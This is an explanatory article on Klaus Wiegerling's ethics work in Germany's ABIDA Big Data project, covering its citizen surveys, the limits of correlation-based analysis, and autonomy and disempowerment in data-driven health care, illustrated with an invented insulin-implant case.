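# Klaus Wiegerling on Big Data and datafication, and his work in the ABIDA project

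## The ABIDA project and Wiegerling's part in it, 2015 to 2019

Klaus Wiegerling (born 1954) is a German philosopher who led the ethics working group of ABIDA (Assessing Big Data), a large study of Big Data that the German government funded from 2015 to 2019. During the project he worked at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Wiegerling's *Bibliographie (Philosophie/Wissenschaft)* (2013) lists a 1984 book on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and later books on media ethics and the human body.

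The ABIDA researchers treated "Big Data" as a loose term. In *Ethics of Big Data*, their introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Nerurkar, Wadephul and Wiegerling (2016) describe it as very large volumes of varied data from sensors, phones, social networks and other sources, together with the technologies that collect, store and process such data at high speed. They add in a footnote that this is not a definition, since words like "large" and "new" mean something only relative to the state of the art. In *Attitudes towards big data practices and the institutional framework of privacy*, Orwat and Schankin (2018) instead use four features that matter to the people the data describes: companies process personal data in bulk, combine data from different parts of a person's life, automate analysis and increasingly decisions, and use the results to predict what people will do and to treat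 them differently.

Datafication (in German *Datafizierung*) is the earlier step of turning things, events and people's behaviour into data that machines can process. A fitness wristband, for example, turns a morning run into a series of pulse readings. KIT's *Big Data* (2015), the press release that announced ABIDA, also used fitness wristbands to explain why the project was needed. Properly linked, such readings could support new medical studies and therapies, but third parties could also obtain them for surveillance or profit.

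Technology assessment, the field in which ITAS works, studies the likely social effects of a technology to advise policymakers and the public. René König and Anika Hügle presented ABIDA's work with citizens in the conference panel *Data-Driven Models of Governance Across Borders* (Arora, Hügle and colleagues, 2017). They trace the field to the 1960s and to a problem with relying on experts. Governments need experts to deal with the risks that technology creates, but experts helped create those risks and often cannot give clear guidance about them. One response is participatory technology assessment, in which researchers bring lay people together and study how they argue.

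### The project and its working groups

The Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded ABIDA. The project's slides from early 2018 give its dates as March 2015 to February 2019, its budget as about 6.4 million euros and its staff as about thirteen full-time equivalents. ITAS led it jointly with the Institute for Information, Telecommunication and Media Law at the University of Münster. The technology researcher Armin Grunwald was spokesman for the Karlsruhe side and the lawyer Thomas Hoeren for Münster. Carsten Orwat, who coordinated the research at ITAS with Reinhard Heil, complained in the KIT press release that earlier studies had mostly examined whether Big Data was technically or economically feasible, or had dwelt on horror scenarios. ABIDA was supposed to investigate how society could shape the technology and propose options for action.

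Five working groups covered the disciplines:

| Working group | Head | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Klaus Wiegerling | ITAS, Karlsruhe |
| Law | Nikolaus Forgó | University of Hanover |
| Sociology | Johannes Weyer | TU Dortmund University |
| Economics | Arnold Picot | LMU Munich |
| Political science | Jeanette Hofmann | WZB Berlin Social Science Center |

The table follows the slides, which matters for Wiegerling's role because ITAS's own project page, *Assessing Big Data (ABIDA)*, does not mention him. The page lists a team of eight, with Grunwald as spokesperson and Heil and Orwat as project leaders. It also omits Michael Nerurkar and Christian Wadephul, the two colleagues who wrote the ethics group's report with Wiegerling. The most likely explanation is that the page credits each of the four outside institutes with leading a working group, and the ethics group was part of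 ITAS itself. The two sources are compatible, since Wiegerling headed one of the five groups and other people ran the project.

Each working group first wrote a basic report (*Basisgutachten*) on Big Data from the perspective of its discipline. *Big Data und Gesellschaft* (Kolany-Raiser, Heil and colleagues, 2018) collects the five reports as a record of the project's first half and opens with the one on ethics. In-depth studies of particular areas of life followed, including finance and insurance, transport, health, work, the home, democracy and science. The project also commissioned reports from outside experts, and ITAS lists fourteen of these, on subjects from the trade in data to the accountability of algorithms. For example, *Bildung für und über Big Data* (Gapski, Tekster and Elias, 2018), written for the Grimme-Institut, examines what media education can and cannot do about Big Data.

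The project also sought views from outside through citizens' conferences in 2016, a telephone survey of the population in 2017 and an online Delphi survey of experts. In a Delphi survey, experts usually answer the same questions more than once and see the group's earlier answers in between. The slides preview the answers of 62 experts, who rated four ways of protecting privacy: state regulation, education, self-protection and measures by companies. C.H. Beck was due to publish a final report in February 2019. This is probably *Big Data* (Kolany-Raiser, Heil and colleagues, 2019), a volume on social challenges and legal solutions that has the same publisher and the project's own editors.

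### What citizens told the project

According to König and Hügle, the three citizens' conferences drew 63 people in all. The project had sent between 1,500 and 3,000 letters to randomly chosen adults in each of three cities, and on average 0.8 percent of those invited came. Each conference lasted a day. Participants read a short text beforehand, then discussed three questions in small groups with trained moderators: whether the state or the individual is responsible, who is in control and whether anyone manipulates our behaviour, and whether humans or computers decide.

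The participants' first priority, according to the ABIDA slides, was education. They wanted above all to know what Big Data can do and what its consequences are, and then to learn how to handle it and protect themselves. Better state regulation came second, with stronger rights to information, harsher penalties and an independent supervisory body. More transparency about data use came third and better data protection fourth. Many participants did not know about rights they already had. Orwat and Schankin add that concerns outweighed hopes at all three conferences, and that many participants had no concrete idea what "Big Data" meant.

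The participants were presumably not typical, since they gave up a day to discuss data, and a question about whether someone manipulates our behaviour invites worried answers. König and Hügle do not claim that their findings are representative. They wanted to learn which lines of argument people use, and 63 people may be enough for that.

The survey was meant to represent adults in Germany. Professional interviewers telephoned randomly chosen residents aged 18 or over, on landlines and mobiles, and completed 1,331 interviews averaging nearly 35 minutes. The interviews took place between 23 February and 20 April 2017, according to KIT (2018), which archives the answers. Orwat, of ITAS, and Andrea Schankin, a KIT researcher in telematics, then weighted the answers to match the population by age, education and other characteristics. The survey drew on the earlier conferences and on the reviews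 from the five disciplines, including ethics, so Wiegerling's group contributed to it at least indirectly.

The conferences had shown how vague the term "Big Data" was, so the interviewers left it out of the main questions and described four situations instead. A shop sets individual prices from a customer profile. A lender judges creditworthiness from a person's income and purchases. A health insurer sets its rates using data from fitness trackers. An employer adjusts pay and working conditions after recording things such as how fast staff type and answer emails. Each respondent heard either the first two or the last two. Later questions added data from the internet, including social networks, and then a computer that makes the decision. When the interviewers asked about the term at the end, 62 percent of respondents had never heard of it.

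Answers hardly differed between the four situations, so Orwat and Schankin report averages across them. The table shows the shares of respondents who agreed and disagreed with some of the statements. The rest chose the middle of the scale or gave no clear answer.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Such differentiation is a good idea if one can benefit from it | 25.4% | 53.9% |
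| The company would only try to increase its profit | 72.1% | 11.5% |
| Using internet data intrudes too far and should be prohibited | 86.3% | 5.0% |
| The computer could make better decisions than a human | 8.4% | 79.7% |
| It is right for the computer to decide alone, without human control | 2.9% | 91.5% |
| The computer should only recommend and a human always decide | 85.6% | 5.3% |

These lopsided results need careful interpretation. Respondents rejected letting a computer decide alone about their prices, credit, insurance or job, but most accepted a computer that makes recommendations, which is already a good deal of Big Data. Orwat and Schankin suggest that the four situations produced such similar answers because all of them could affect a person's living conditions. These answers don't show what the same people think of automatic route planning. Whether a computer would decide better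 than a human is also partly a question of fact, which an opinion poll cannot settle.

ITAS's summary, *Attitudes towards big data practices* (2019), reports that people mostly reject automated decisions irrespective of demographic characteristics or personal values. Orwat and Schankin's report supports this only indirectly. They looked for links between people's answers and their age, sex, income, education, computer use and values, and found only weak ones. But they tested only the eight statements whose answers varied enough to make testing worthwhile, and none of these concerned automated decisions. The claim rests instead on how nearly unanimous the answers about automated decisions were. Since 91.5 percent of respondents rejected such decisions, no large group can have disagreed, though a small one could have.

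The survey's best-known finding is that 51.1 percent of Germans had never heard of their legal right to ask a company or public authority what data it processes about them. The slides previewed this figure, and the published report confirms it. For the share who did know, the report gives 48.4 percent in the table and 48.8 percent in the text. The table's figures add up to 100 and match the slides. In the population as a whole, 11.5 percent had ever used the right, or roughly one in four of those who knew about it, and 6.5 percent had asked for data to be corrected or erased. These figures are from early 2017, a year before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect and brought these rights much more publicity.

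Respondents supported nearly all the proposed changes. Almost 98 percent wanted schools to teach the opportunities and risks of data processing, and 91.6 percent wanted harsher penalties for misuse. Because respondents could choose as many measures as they liked, these answers cannot confirm the order of priorities from the conferences. More than half also agreed that everyone is solely responsible for protecting their own data, which, as Orwat and Schankin point out, contradicts the demand for more state action.

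### The 2016 journal issue

While the project was running its citizens' conferences, Wiegerling, Nerurkar and Wadephul edited an issue of the *International Review of Information Ethics* on Big Data, which appeared in May 2016. All three signed the introduction, so its arguments are their joint work.

They start with an objection to their own subject, asking why Big Data needs its own ethics. Whether a Big Data application works is a question for computer science, and whether it is profitable is a question for economics. General ethics and the ethics of technology already cover misuse.

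Nerurkar and colleagues answer by pointing to the reach of these technologies. They use "Big Data" to mean technologies that are embedded in society, and affect it, to an unusually high degree. Such technologies may make a process cheaper or faster, as any technology may, but they could also change how people understand themselves and their social and political life. No single discipline is enough to understand that kind of change fully. The editors therefore treat "Big Data" as an "integrative concept", a term under which ethics, law, psychology, economics and other fields can discuss one phenomenon that is technical at its core and social in its impact. This is a reason for a common discussion more than for a new branch of ethics. The introduction names no moral principle that applies only to Big Data, and the values it discusses, autonomy, privacy and political freedom, are old ones.

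The first issue is autonomy. A system may draw seemingly highly accurate knowledge about a person from a large store of data and act on that person's presumed wishes before the person has expressed any. Even if the system chooses what the person would have chosen, the person has not made the decision. The editors write ironically of systems "liberating" us from having to make our own decisions.

The editors argue that autonomy depends on privacy, because people deliberate and decide in a truly free way only when they have a private realm that is safe from observation and intervention. They add that people must also feel and know that this realm is safe. If this second requirement is right, a company or a state can damage somebody's autonomy without ever looking at that person's data, as long as the person believes they might be looking.

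In ABIDA's own survey, carried out a year later, 69.9 percent of respondents said that, with the four situations in mind, they would be careful not to reveal anything negative about themselves online, and 35.1 percent said they would post things to put themselves in a favourable light. These are statements of intention about situations that most respondents had probably never faced. Orwat and Schankin also cite a study of actual behaviour, in which Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people searched less for sensitive terms, especially medical ones, after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in 2013. So the belief that someone is watching does change what people do. The editors' stronger claim, that free deliberation is impossible without a secure private realm, seems too strong. Dissidents who know that the police are listening still make up their own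 minds, and often suffer greatly for it. A weaker claim, that observation makes free decisions harder and rarer, fits the evidence and would still give privacy much of the importance the editors want for it.

The six articles in the issue take up these themes in particular settings. Harald Weston asks whether lenders can use predictive analytics to measure a borrower's character, and argues that the surveillance this requires restricts people's choices and self-development. Arne Manzeschke, Galia Assadi and Willy Viehöver examine technology that monitors and assists people in their homes. Jessica Heesen takes a more balanced view than most, arguing that Big Data could undermine the public sphere but that careful analysis of it could also help citizens to participate. Andreas Kaminski and Philipp Richter ask whether Big Data, usually seen as a threat, might free people from illusions about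 themselves. Regine Buschauer analyses the language of vision in talk about Big Data.

Bruno Gransche compares the results of Big Data analysis to an oracle. They promise foreknowledge without scientific theories and models, he argues, so people can only believe in them. In their introduction to the issue, Nerurkar and colleagues ask more generally how data, information, knowledge and theory are related, and what sense it makes to call data a "raw material" that one can "mine". Some advocates of Big Data expected it to make scientific models and theories obsolete, which would mean that data give direct and undistorted access to reality. Nerurkar and colleagues think this claim needs a thorough critique, though most of their issue is about ethics.

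## The 2018 report on knowledge: data, correlation and explanation

The ethics group's basic report fills the first 68 pages of the 2018 volume by Kolany-Raiser and colleagues. It again addresses whether data can replace theory, a question the 2016 journal issue had mostly left open. Wiegerling wrote the introduction and the part on health care, Christian Wadephul the part on science, and Michael Nerurkar the part on finance. The conclusion has no named author. The three thank eight other members of the working group, five of whom had written for the 2016 issue, but add that the text does not necessarily reflect the eight members' opinions.

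They wanted to identify which uses of Big Data raise ethical problems and prepare the ground for judging those uses, not to solve the problems themselves. Wiegerling begins by distrusting both sides of the public debate. He writes that vendors make extravagant promises because they have something to sell, while newspapers respond by warning of total surveillance. He doubts that the people who issue or read such warnings understand the technology well enough to judge it rationally.

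### The claim that data can replace theory

Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, gave the best-known statement of this claim in his 2008 essay *The End of Theory*. He pointed out that Google ranks web pages without a theory of what makes a page good, and translates languages without knowing them. He argued that scientists could likewise let computers search enormous data sets for patterns and accept that correlation is enough. *Datenschwemme (BD2015)*, a page on a philosophy course's wiki, reproduces a passage in which he asks readers to stop thinking of "data as something that can be visualized in its totality". Anderson also credited Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, with saying that all models are wrong and that one can increasingly succeed without them. Norvig later denied having said it and called the statement silly.

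The hope is older than the essay. Ritschel and Müller (2016) collected articles on it in *Big Data als Theorieersatz*, for the journal *Berliner Debatte Initial*. In one of them, the sociologist Jan-Felix Schrape goes back to the computer scientist Peter Denning, who in 1990 wanted machines to find patterns in data and make predictions without necessarily understanding what the patterns mean. Denning was looking for a way to cope with too much information, a much more modest aim than Anderson's.

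Wiegerling's opening pages mention a "new methodological paradigm" for the sciences among the promises of Big Data, without naming Anderson or any other advocate. The three authors then ask how much the results of data mining and machine learning explain, and how reliable they are in practice. These are separate qualities, since a barometer can reliably predict storms without explaining them. Anderson's examples are all of successful prediction or sorting, so even if he is right about all of them, it doesn't follow that science can stop explaining.

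### Data quality

Wiegerling devotes about four pages to basic problems in the philosophy of science and technology, under five headings: the negligibility of data quality, correlation before the search for causes, datafication as articulation and disarticulation, similarity as a cultural ascription, and the "data society" as falling short of the knowledge and information society. In *Ethische Dimensionen der Digitalisierung im Gesundheitswesen*, Wiegerling and Heil (2019) return to several of these themes, using medicine as their example.

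"Negligibility" (*Vernachlässigbarkeit*) is a stronger word than neglect, because it implies that quality stops mattering once there is enough data. This is true for random errors. If a million bathroom scales are each off by a random amount, the errors largely cancel, and the average gets ten times more accurate with every hundredfold increase in readings. But if every scale reads two kilograms too high, the average will also be two kilograms too high, however many people step on them. The expected squared error of the average is *b*² + σ²/*n*, where *b* is the error common to all readings, σ the random spread and *n* the number of readings, so more data shrinks only the second term.

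Errors of the first kind are common in the data that ABIDA studied. People who buy fitness wristbands are presumably healthier than average, and selling more wristbands to similar people does not correct this. The political scientists in the same volume report early findings that Big Data procedures contain distortions of their own and can discriminate, although people often expect them to be neutral.

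People can only discover a shared error by comparing the data with something else. Wiegerling and Heil observe that doctors can check measurements against their overall impression of the patient. Lay people who monitor themselves at home usually lack the expertise to see how vital signs are related, so they are less able to notice that something is wrong.

### Correlation and causes

Wiegerling and Heil warn that a "correlativism" could replace aetiology, the study of what causes a disease. If this happens, they argue, patients will come to depend on systems that stabilise their bodily condition without healing them.

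Statisticians have long worried about correlations, and they can correct part of the problem. The following calculation is an illustration, not Wiegerling's own. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 unrelated variables about a group of people. These form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. By the usual convention, a correlation is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong in no more than 5 percent of cases. About 24,975 pairs will pass this test, all of them meaningless. Doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples the number of false findings.

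A stricter threshold removes nearly all of these false findings. If the researcher divides the 5 percent by the number of pairs, the threshold for each correlation becomes about one in ten million, and the expected number of false findings in the entire collection falls to 0.05. However, many weak but real connections also fail this test. The researcher can instead test the 24,975 pairs again on fresh data, where about 1,249 will pass a second time and about 62 a third time. Large samples also help, which critics of Big Data tend to overlook. With 100 people, a chance correlation must reach about 0.2 to count as significant. With a million people, 0.002 is enough, but a sensible analyst would ignore a correlation that small.

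None of this helps against a hidden common cause. Smoking stains people's fingers and also gives them lung cancer. Suppose that smoking correlates at 0.7 with each and that nothing else connects the two. Stained fingers and cancer then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This correlation passes any threshold and turns up again in every fresh sample. If the data include smoking, the analyst can compare smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, and the correlation disappears. If nobody recorded smoking, the analyst can't tell from the correlation that it is missing. Stained fingers might be enough for an insurer who only wants to predict cancer, but cleaning them won't help a doctor prevent it.

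Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, had both kinds of problem. David Lazer and colleagues described them in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014). The service's developers had compared some 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points on actual flu, so they were likely to pick up terms that merely happened to be popular in winter. From August 2011 the service overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. But Lazer and colleagues also found that Google's estimates were useful when corrected with independent data, since combining them with slightly outdated official figures gave better results than either source alone.

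This supports Wiegerling's concern about causes, though not quite the conclusion that he and Heil draw about healing. A system that keeps a patient's blood pressure stable must already rely on some causal knowledge, since it has to adjust the dose of a drug that changes blood pressure. Causal knowledge also doesn't guarantee a cure. Doctors know why people with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but insulin only manages the disease. No one can tell from correlation alone what will happen after an intervention, and that matters for stabilising patients as much as for healing them. Wiegerling and Heil accept that correlations across many similar cases could bring new insights into rare diseases and point to physiological connections that researchers have missed.

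### What datafication leaves out

The smoking example depends on what somebody decided to record, and Wiegerling's paired terms "articulation and disarticulation" seem to concern this kind of selection. Wiegerling and Heil don't define the second term, but they list "disarticulations" alongside measurement gaps and the imprecise transfer of statistical results to individuals as reasons why a patient's condition need not match the physiological data. A plausible reading is that datafication brings out some features of a thing clearly and, in doing so, separates them from other features or drops those others. For example, a blood pressure monitor records 150 over 95, but not that the patient has just climbed four flights of stairs or argued with her son.

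On this reading, the point applies to all measurement, and an engineer could respond by adding a step counter. Wiegerling and Heil's more fundamental argument against complete datafication is that human beings have only "discursive and perspectival" access to the world, meaning that they grasp it through concepts and from a particular standpoint. Translating the world completely into data would require a view from no standpoint, so gaps between measured values will remain however many sensors people install.

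That is a good argument against the view that data give undistorted access to reality, which Nerurkar and colleagues had already criticized in 2016. It is a weaker argument for relying on people. Wiegerling and Heil conclude that only patients, doctors and nurses can close the gap between data and reality. But if the gap exists because human access to the world is perspectival, then the doctor's impression is selective too, and so is every scientific theory. Doctors and machines each miss things the other registers.

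Even if this objection is right, doctors have a reason to keep examining patients. They do not see the whole of reality, but they can ask a question that nobody thought of when designing the data set, such as whether the patient has just climbed the stairs. The examination and the data set have different gaps, so using both is better than using one, provided that someone compares them.

### Similarity and the data society

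Many data-driven systems work by finding similar cases. Wiegerling and Heil describe systems that compare a surgery in progress with earlier surgeries on similar patients and recommend what to do next. The recommendation may match the statistics but conflict with the surgeon's knowledge and intuition. They also note that assessments of illness differ considerably between cultures, and that cultural dispositions affect how people evaluate a system's results.

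Wiegerling's heading describes similarity as something that a culture ascribes, and a simple example shows why the data alone don't determine it. Suppose a patient is 70 and has a systolic blood pressure of 140. One earlier patient was 50 with the same pressure, and another was 70 with a pressure of 160. Each differs from the new patient by 20 units, so they seem equally similar. If the programmer enters the same ages in decades, the first differs by only 2 units and becomes by far the better match.

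The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a general result of this kind, the "ugly duckling theorem". It treats every possible grouping of a set of objects as a property and gives all properties equal weight. Two swans and a duckling can form eight groups, including the empty one. Any two of the birds appear together in exactly two of these groups, the pair itself and the group of all three. So the swans have no more in common with each other than with the duckling. Anyone who finds the swans more alike is giving some properties more weight than others.

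Wiegerling's further point, that culture makes this decision, holds for the purpose of a comparison. A hospital can derive the weights from data by choosing those that best predict which patients survive, so the weights are neither arbitrary nor a matter of local custom. But somebody chose survival as the thing to predict, and could have chosen pain, cost or days in hospital, which would give different weights and different "similar" patients. Once people have fixed the purpose, whether one measure of similarity serves it better than another is an empirical question.

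The last of the five points compares kinds of society. In 2016, Nerurkar and colleagues asked whether "data societies" might be a better name for modern Western countries than "information societies" or "knowledge societies", but left the question open. Wiegerling answered it in his 2018 heading, which describes the data society as an *Unterbietung*, a falling short of the other two. For example, a thermometer reading of 39.2 is a datum, the fact that a child's temperature has risen since morning is information, and understanding why an infection causes fever is knowledge. A country could collect more and more readings while fewer of its people understood them. Wiegerling and Heil fear something similar in medicine, where professionals who trust the data too much may lose their implicit knowledge and their ability to act intuitively.

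Schrape's history in Ritschel and Müller shows that the older labels for society began largely as economic ones. When Fritz Machlup introduced the "knowledge economy" in 1962, he was counting industries that produced knowledge or processed information, which made up almost 30 percent of the American national product. That figure did not measure how much Americans understood. The data society may be worse than the ideal of a knowledge society, but showing that it is worse than the society before it would require evidence about what people knew then and know now.

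### Wadephul on abduction

In his part of the report, Wadephul considers the more favourable possibility that scientists could use Big Data analysis as an exploratory tool for abduction. He had already asked in an article for Ritschel and Müller's issue whether Big Data would lead to an "abductive turn" in the sciences, and in 2018 he again puts the proposal as a question. He raises it because natural scientists now produce so much measurement and model data.

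Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described it in three steps: someone observes a surprising fact; if a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be unsurprising; so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis still has to be tested.

Suppose a hospital's records show that patients on a certain blood pressure drug seldom develop dementia. One hypothesis is that the drug protects blood vessels in the brain. Another is that doctors prescribe it mainly to patients who are already fitter. Either would explain the observation, but they lead to different predictions. If the drug protects the brain, a randomised trial should show an effect. If doctors are just choosing fitter patients, the difference should vanish when researchers compare equally fit people.

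In this scheme, a search for correlations produces the surprising fact but not yet the hypothesis. A program might also suggest hypotheses, but someone would still have to test them. Platonova, in *Development of Abduction Method in Digital Science*, similarly recommends combining abduction with induction and deduction, and adds that researchers must consider the quality of the data and the context they came from.

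Treating correlations as suspicions makes chance findings much less dangerous, because a false one only wastes a test and nobody needs to believe it in the meantime. Testing can still be too expensive. If testing one correlation cost 10,000 euros, testing all 24,975 from the example above would cost about 250 million. Researchers would have to choose the promising ones using what they already know about how the world works, so they would need theory before the first experiment.

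Wadephul himself worries that science becomes "precarious" when nobody can control or check the analyses. Google Flu Trends is again a fitting example, since Lazer and colleagues complained that Google had never documented the search terms it used. Wadephul also worries that people underestimate how much interpretation the results need and expect them to be adequate as they stand.

Wadephul and Wiegerling agree on interpretation. Wiegerling and Heil describe medical systems as highly sophisticated tools whose results people must interpret, and they expect the sort of exploratory gains for rare diseases that Wadephul has in mind. The two approaches also complement each other. Wiegerling emphasises what is missing from data, and abduction is one of the few ways to find it, because a hypothesis can refer to something that nobody has measured. For example, a researcher puzzled by a link between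 stained fingers and cancer might think of smoking, and then ask patients about it.

### The reply from data-driven science

Defenders of statistics without theory can point to machine translation. In *Im Schatten von Big Data?*, Hirschle retells a joke, supposedly from Microsoft's translation team, that the translations improved whenever a linguist left. He doesn't know whether the joke is authentic, but he confirms that Microsoft, IBM and Google treat translation as a mathematical problem. The example is awkward for Wiegerling because language is full of culture and context, so one might have expected this approach to fail there.

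Translation also differs from many other tasks in that any bilingual reader can check the result within seconds, and the sentence does not change because a computer has translated it. When a bank refuses a loan because it predicts that the customer will default, the refusal changes what happens, and the bank never learns whether the prediction was right. The economists in the volume by Kolany-Raiser and colleagues accordingly distinguish predictions about technical systems from predictions about social life.

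The better reply is that data-driven science can look for causes too. In *Big Data* (2021), Wolfgang Pietsch, a philosopher at the Technical University of Munich, places the dispute within an older one between inductivism, which builds general laws from observations, and hypothetico-deductivism, which starts with a hypothesis and tests its consequences. He had argued in a 2016 article, *The Causal Nature of Modeling with Big Data*, that some of the algorithms in use identify causes through a form of induction that eliminates alternatives. If two cases differ in only one relevant respect and have different outcomes, that respect made the difference. Such pairs are rare in a small data set, but a very large and varied one may contain thousands. It may include, for example, furniture restorers who have stained fingers but have never smoked.

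This answers the charge that Big Data has to stop at correlation, and it makes the size of the data an advantage. It works only if the data record every relevant factor, or if the unrecorded factors do not vary with the suspected cause. Judging whether this is so requires knowledge of the subject. The condition probably holds much more often in some fields than in others. An expert report for ABIDA describes the influence of Big Data as obvious in sciences that already use large amounts of data, but as far from obvious in the humanities and in the social sciences concerned with what people mean by their actions. A historian who wants to know why a government went to war in a particular year has only one case, and no amount of data will supply a second that differs in a single respect.

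## The 2018 report on people: health care, autonomy and decision

Like historians, doctors face the problem of working with single cases. Wiegerling and Heil quote a medieval maxim that there is no science of individual things, and use it to challenge the promise that digital technology will make medicine more individual. They argue that good doctors have always treated patients as individuals, and that a digital tool helps only if doctors use it well.

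In the 2018 report, Wiegerling examines what happens to patients and staff when such tools start to act on their own. The ethics group set out only to identify ethical questions, so he uses the report's introduction to set out a framework for recognising them. He explains much of this framework more fully in the 2019 article with Heil and in *Entlastung vs. Entmündigung* (2014) ("Relief versus disempowerment"), an essay on assistive technology for old, disabled and sick people.

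### Law and ethics

The starting point, as Kolany-Raiser and colleagues summarise it, is that legal rules do not necessarily express a moral claim. Wiegerling and Heil give the example of an operating theatre. The law regulates what surgeons and nurses may each do, but a nurse could face a situation in which she ought to exceed her powers even though the law would not cover her. Conversely, many actions are legal but morally wrong.

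They fear that people who confuse the two will stop thinking ethically. They also believe that tighter laws leave individuals less room to weigh things up, and suspect that building moral rules into self-driving cars could make people less willing to take responsibility. This seems one-sided, because patients also need protection from doctors who weigh things up badly, and a strict rule is often the best protection they have.

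### Who acts, and what is real

Wiegerling uses "metaethics" for the conditions that must hold before people can discuss an action ethically. The word usually means the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. For Wiegerling's conditions to hold, an identifiable person must have acted, must have been able to tell what the situation really was, and must have had a choice, because people can only be responsible for what they have chosen. Telling what the situation really is gets harder in surroundings shaped by media, where people see much of their situation on screens. The basic assumption of the inquiry is therefore decision, meaning conscious and chosen action.

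In 2014, Wiegerling gave the example of an implant that continuously measures a diabetic's blood sugar and releases insulin from a reservoir, so that the patient no longer has to check and inject. Suppose a baker who starts work at three in the morning has such an implant. (The baker and the figures about her are invented for illustration.) One night the implant gives her too much insulin. Neither she, her sleeping doctor nor the programmer chose that dose. Wiegerling and Heil would not say that the implant decided it either, because in their view autonomous systems do not think, act or decide, but produce results that people accept as decisions.

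Her display shows a normal value although she feels shaky. Glucose sensors usually measure sugar in the tissue under the skin, where changes appear some minutes later than in the blood, so her feeling may be more accurate than the display.

Ethical discussion is still possible because people can judge each of the choices involved. The baker chose to have the implant, her doctor prescribed it, and the manufacturer chose how cautious to make the program. With this technology, more people make the decisions, and they make them earlier. They still bear responsibility, though it is harder to assign.

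### Dignity, autonomy and subsidiarity

Wiegerling bases his judgments on three guiding values, including dignity and autonomy. Dignity is the inalienable right to be treated as a unique being and an end in oneself, never merely in a role such as "patient". Autonomy is the right to lead one's own life. In 2014 Wiegerling called autonomy an ideal that nobody fully reaches in a complex society, and connected it to dignity through the rule that even people who have permanently lost their autonomy must be treated as if they had it.

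Subsidiarity, a principle from Catholic social teaching, requires that lower levels of society settle whatever they can themselves, so a town should not decide for a family, nor a family for a competent adult. For Wiegerling and Heil, the principle protects people against paternalism even when paternalism would serve society's interests, and it makes power legitimate only if many people share that power.

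Wiegerling and Heil separate ethics from law, yet they take these values from the German constitution, chiefly its first two articles. The 2014 essay uses Kant to argue for autonomy and dignity, then derives subsidiarity from them. On that reading, the constitution records values that are justified independently of it, so a doctor in another country could accept them too.

The 2014 version of subsidiarity has a more serious difficulty. Wiegerling writes there that nothing an autonomous person can decide and do herself may be taken from her. Taken literally, this forbids the baker's implant, since she can inject insulin herself. He cannot mean that, because he also thinks an ageing society needs assistive systems to care for people humanely. The principle makes sense if it forbids taking tasks away from people against their will but allows them to hand tasks over.

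### From a pattern to a dose

Wiegerling begins his analysis of health care with the expectation that some Big Data systems will support doctors, therapists and nurses, and that others will do some of their work independently. He then asks what criteria a system uses to pick patterns out of a stream of data, and what criteria it acts on.

In the baker's case the pattern could be a trend. Her blood sugar is 160 milligrams per decilitre and has been rising by 4 every five minutes. If this continues, it will reach 160 + 6 × 4 = 184 in half an hour. The program releases insulin whenever the forecast exceeds 180, so it releases some now. But the baker is about to spend an hour carrying sacks of flour, which will lower her blood sugar anyway, and with the extra insulin it may fall too far.

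A motion sensor would improve the forecast, but it would not show whether 180 is the right threshold. A lower threshold would protect her eyes and kidneys over the years but make a dangerous low more likely tonight. Data can show how large each risk is, but somebody has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

Wiegerling and Heil mention, only briefly, an example with higher stakes. Developers have built systems that estimate how likely a seriously ill patient is to die within a given period, to help decide when to move the patient from curative treatment to palliative care, which is cheaper. Even a perfectly accurate probability does not show when to stop trying to cure someone. Whoever sets the threshold for moving patients decides for all of them at once, and a hospital short of money has a reason to set it low. Wiegerling warned in 2014 that assistive systems built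 to put economy first can conceal inhumane conditions.

### Protecting the person

The implant also records the baker's days, including roughly when she eats. Wiegerling asks in 2018 whether processing and passing on such data endangers patients' personal rights. Wiegerling and Heil see a moral danger as well as the familiar one of misuse. When medicine concentrates on prevention, it monitors people who are still healthy, and others may then blame those who fall ill for not looking after themselves. They expect people who refuse to take part in prevention to lose advantages, and think this more likely than outright penalties. They call for limits on linking health data with other areas of life.

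They also say that Germany is much closer to Chinese schemes for scoring citizens' behaviour than people commonly assume. German public health insurers pay bonuses for check-ups and exercise, which fits the prediction about advantages. But the insurers base contributions on income, not health, so the comparison with China goes too far.

Wiegerling and Heil also see a danger to dignity when a patient counts only as an example of a category or as the thing a data set refers to. In *Empowerment and incapacitation*, Wiegerling (2015) argues that people understand what is unique about their own lives through stories of how they differ from the general picture. The baker might say that her readings are never normal in the weeks before Christmas, when she bakes twice as much. A good doctor would want to hear this and might change the treatment as a result.

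### Relief and disempowerment

Wiegerling's health-care analysis centres on the conflict between relief (*Entlastung*) and disempowerment (*Entmündigung*). Courts once also used the term *Entmündigung* for declaring an adult incapable of managing his or her own affairs.

Wiegerling takes the idea of relief from the philosopher Arnold Gehlen. Gehlen argued that humans have duller senses and less reliable instincts than other animals, and survive because habits, tools and institutions relieve them of constant effort and free their energy for other things. Relief is therefore part of any human life, and Wiegerling accepts it where it restores or replaces a lost ability. But he thinks complete relief would leave people with nothing to decide, and they would no longer be leading their own lives.

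For Wiegerling, disempowerment begins when others see someone only as a sick, disabled or old person, or when a system withholds options that the user could easily have understood, even for the user's own good. Autonomous people sometimes choose against their health, for something they value more or just for a moment's pleasure. An implant that locked the bakery fridge when the baker wanted to try her own cream cakes would treat her like a child.

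Wiegerling's most practical test is whether users can opt out of a system. They must be able to see what it is doing. They must also be able to switch functions off and do without its support for a while, unless they need that support to survive. He accepts that this carries risks, and even that a temporary restriction may serve a person's long-term intentions better than always respecting a passing mood.

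The exception for survival seems to deny the patients who depend most on a system the right to switch it off. Many diabetics die without insulin, but the baker can get hers from a syringe, so her need for it should not by itself take away her right to switch off the implant. Wiegerling's test should therefore be whether she can leave this system for another form of support. That depends on whether she still knows how to work out a dose. After ten years with the implant, she may be too afraid to switch it off, even if the switch works perfectly.

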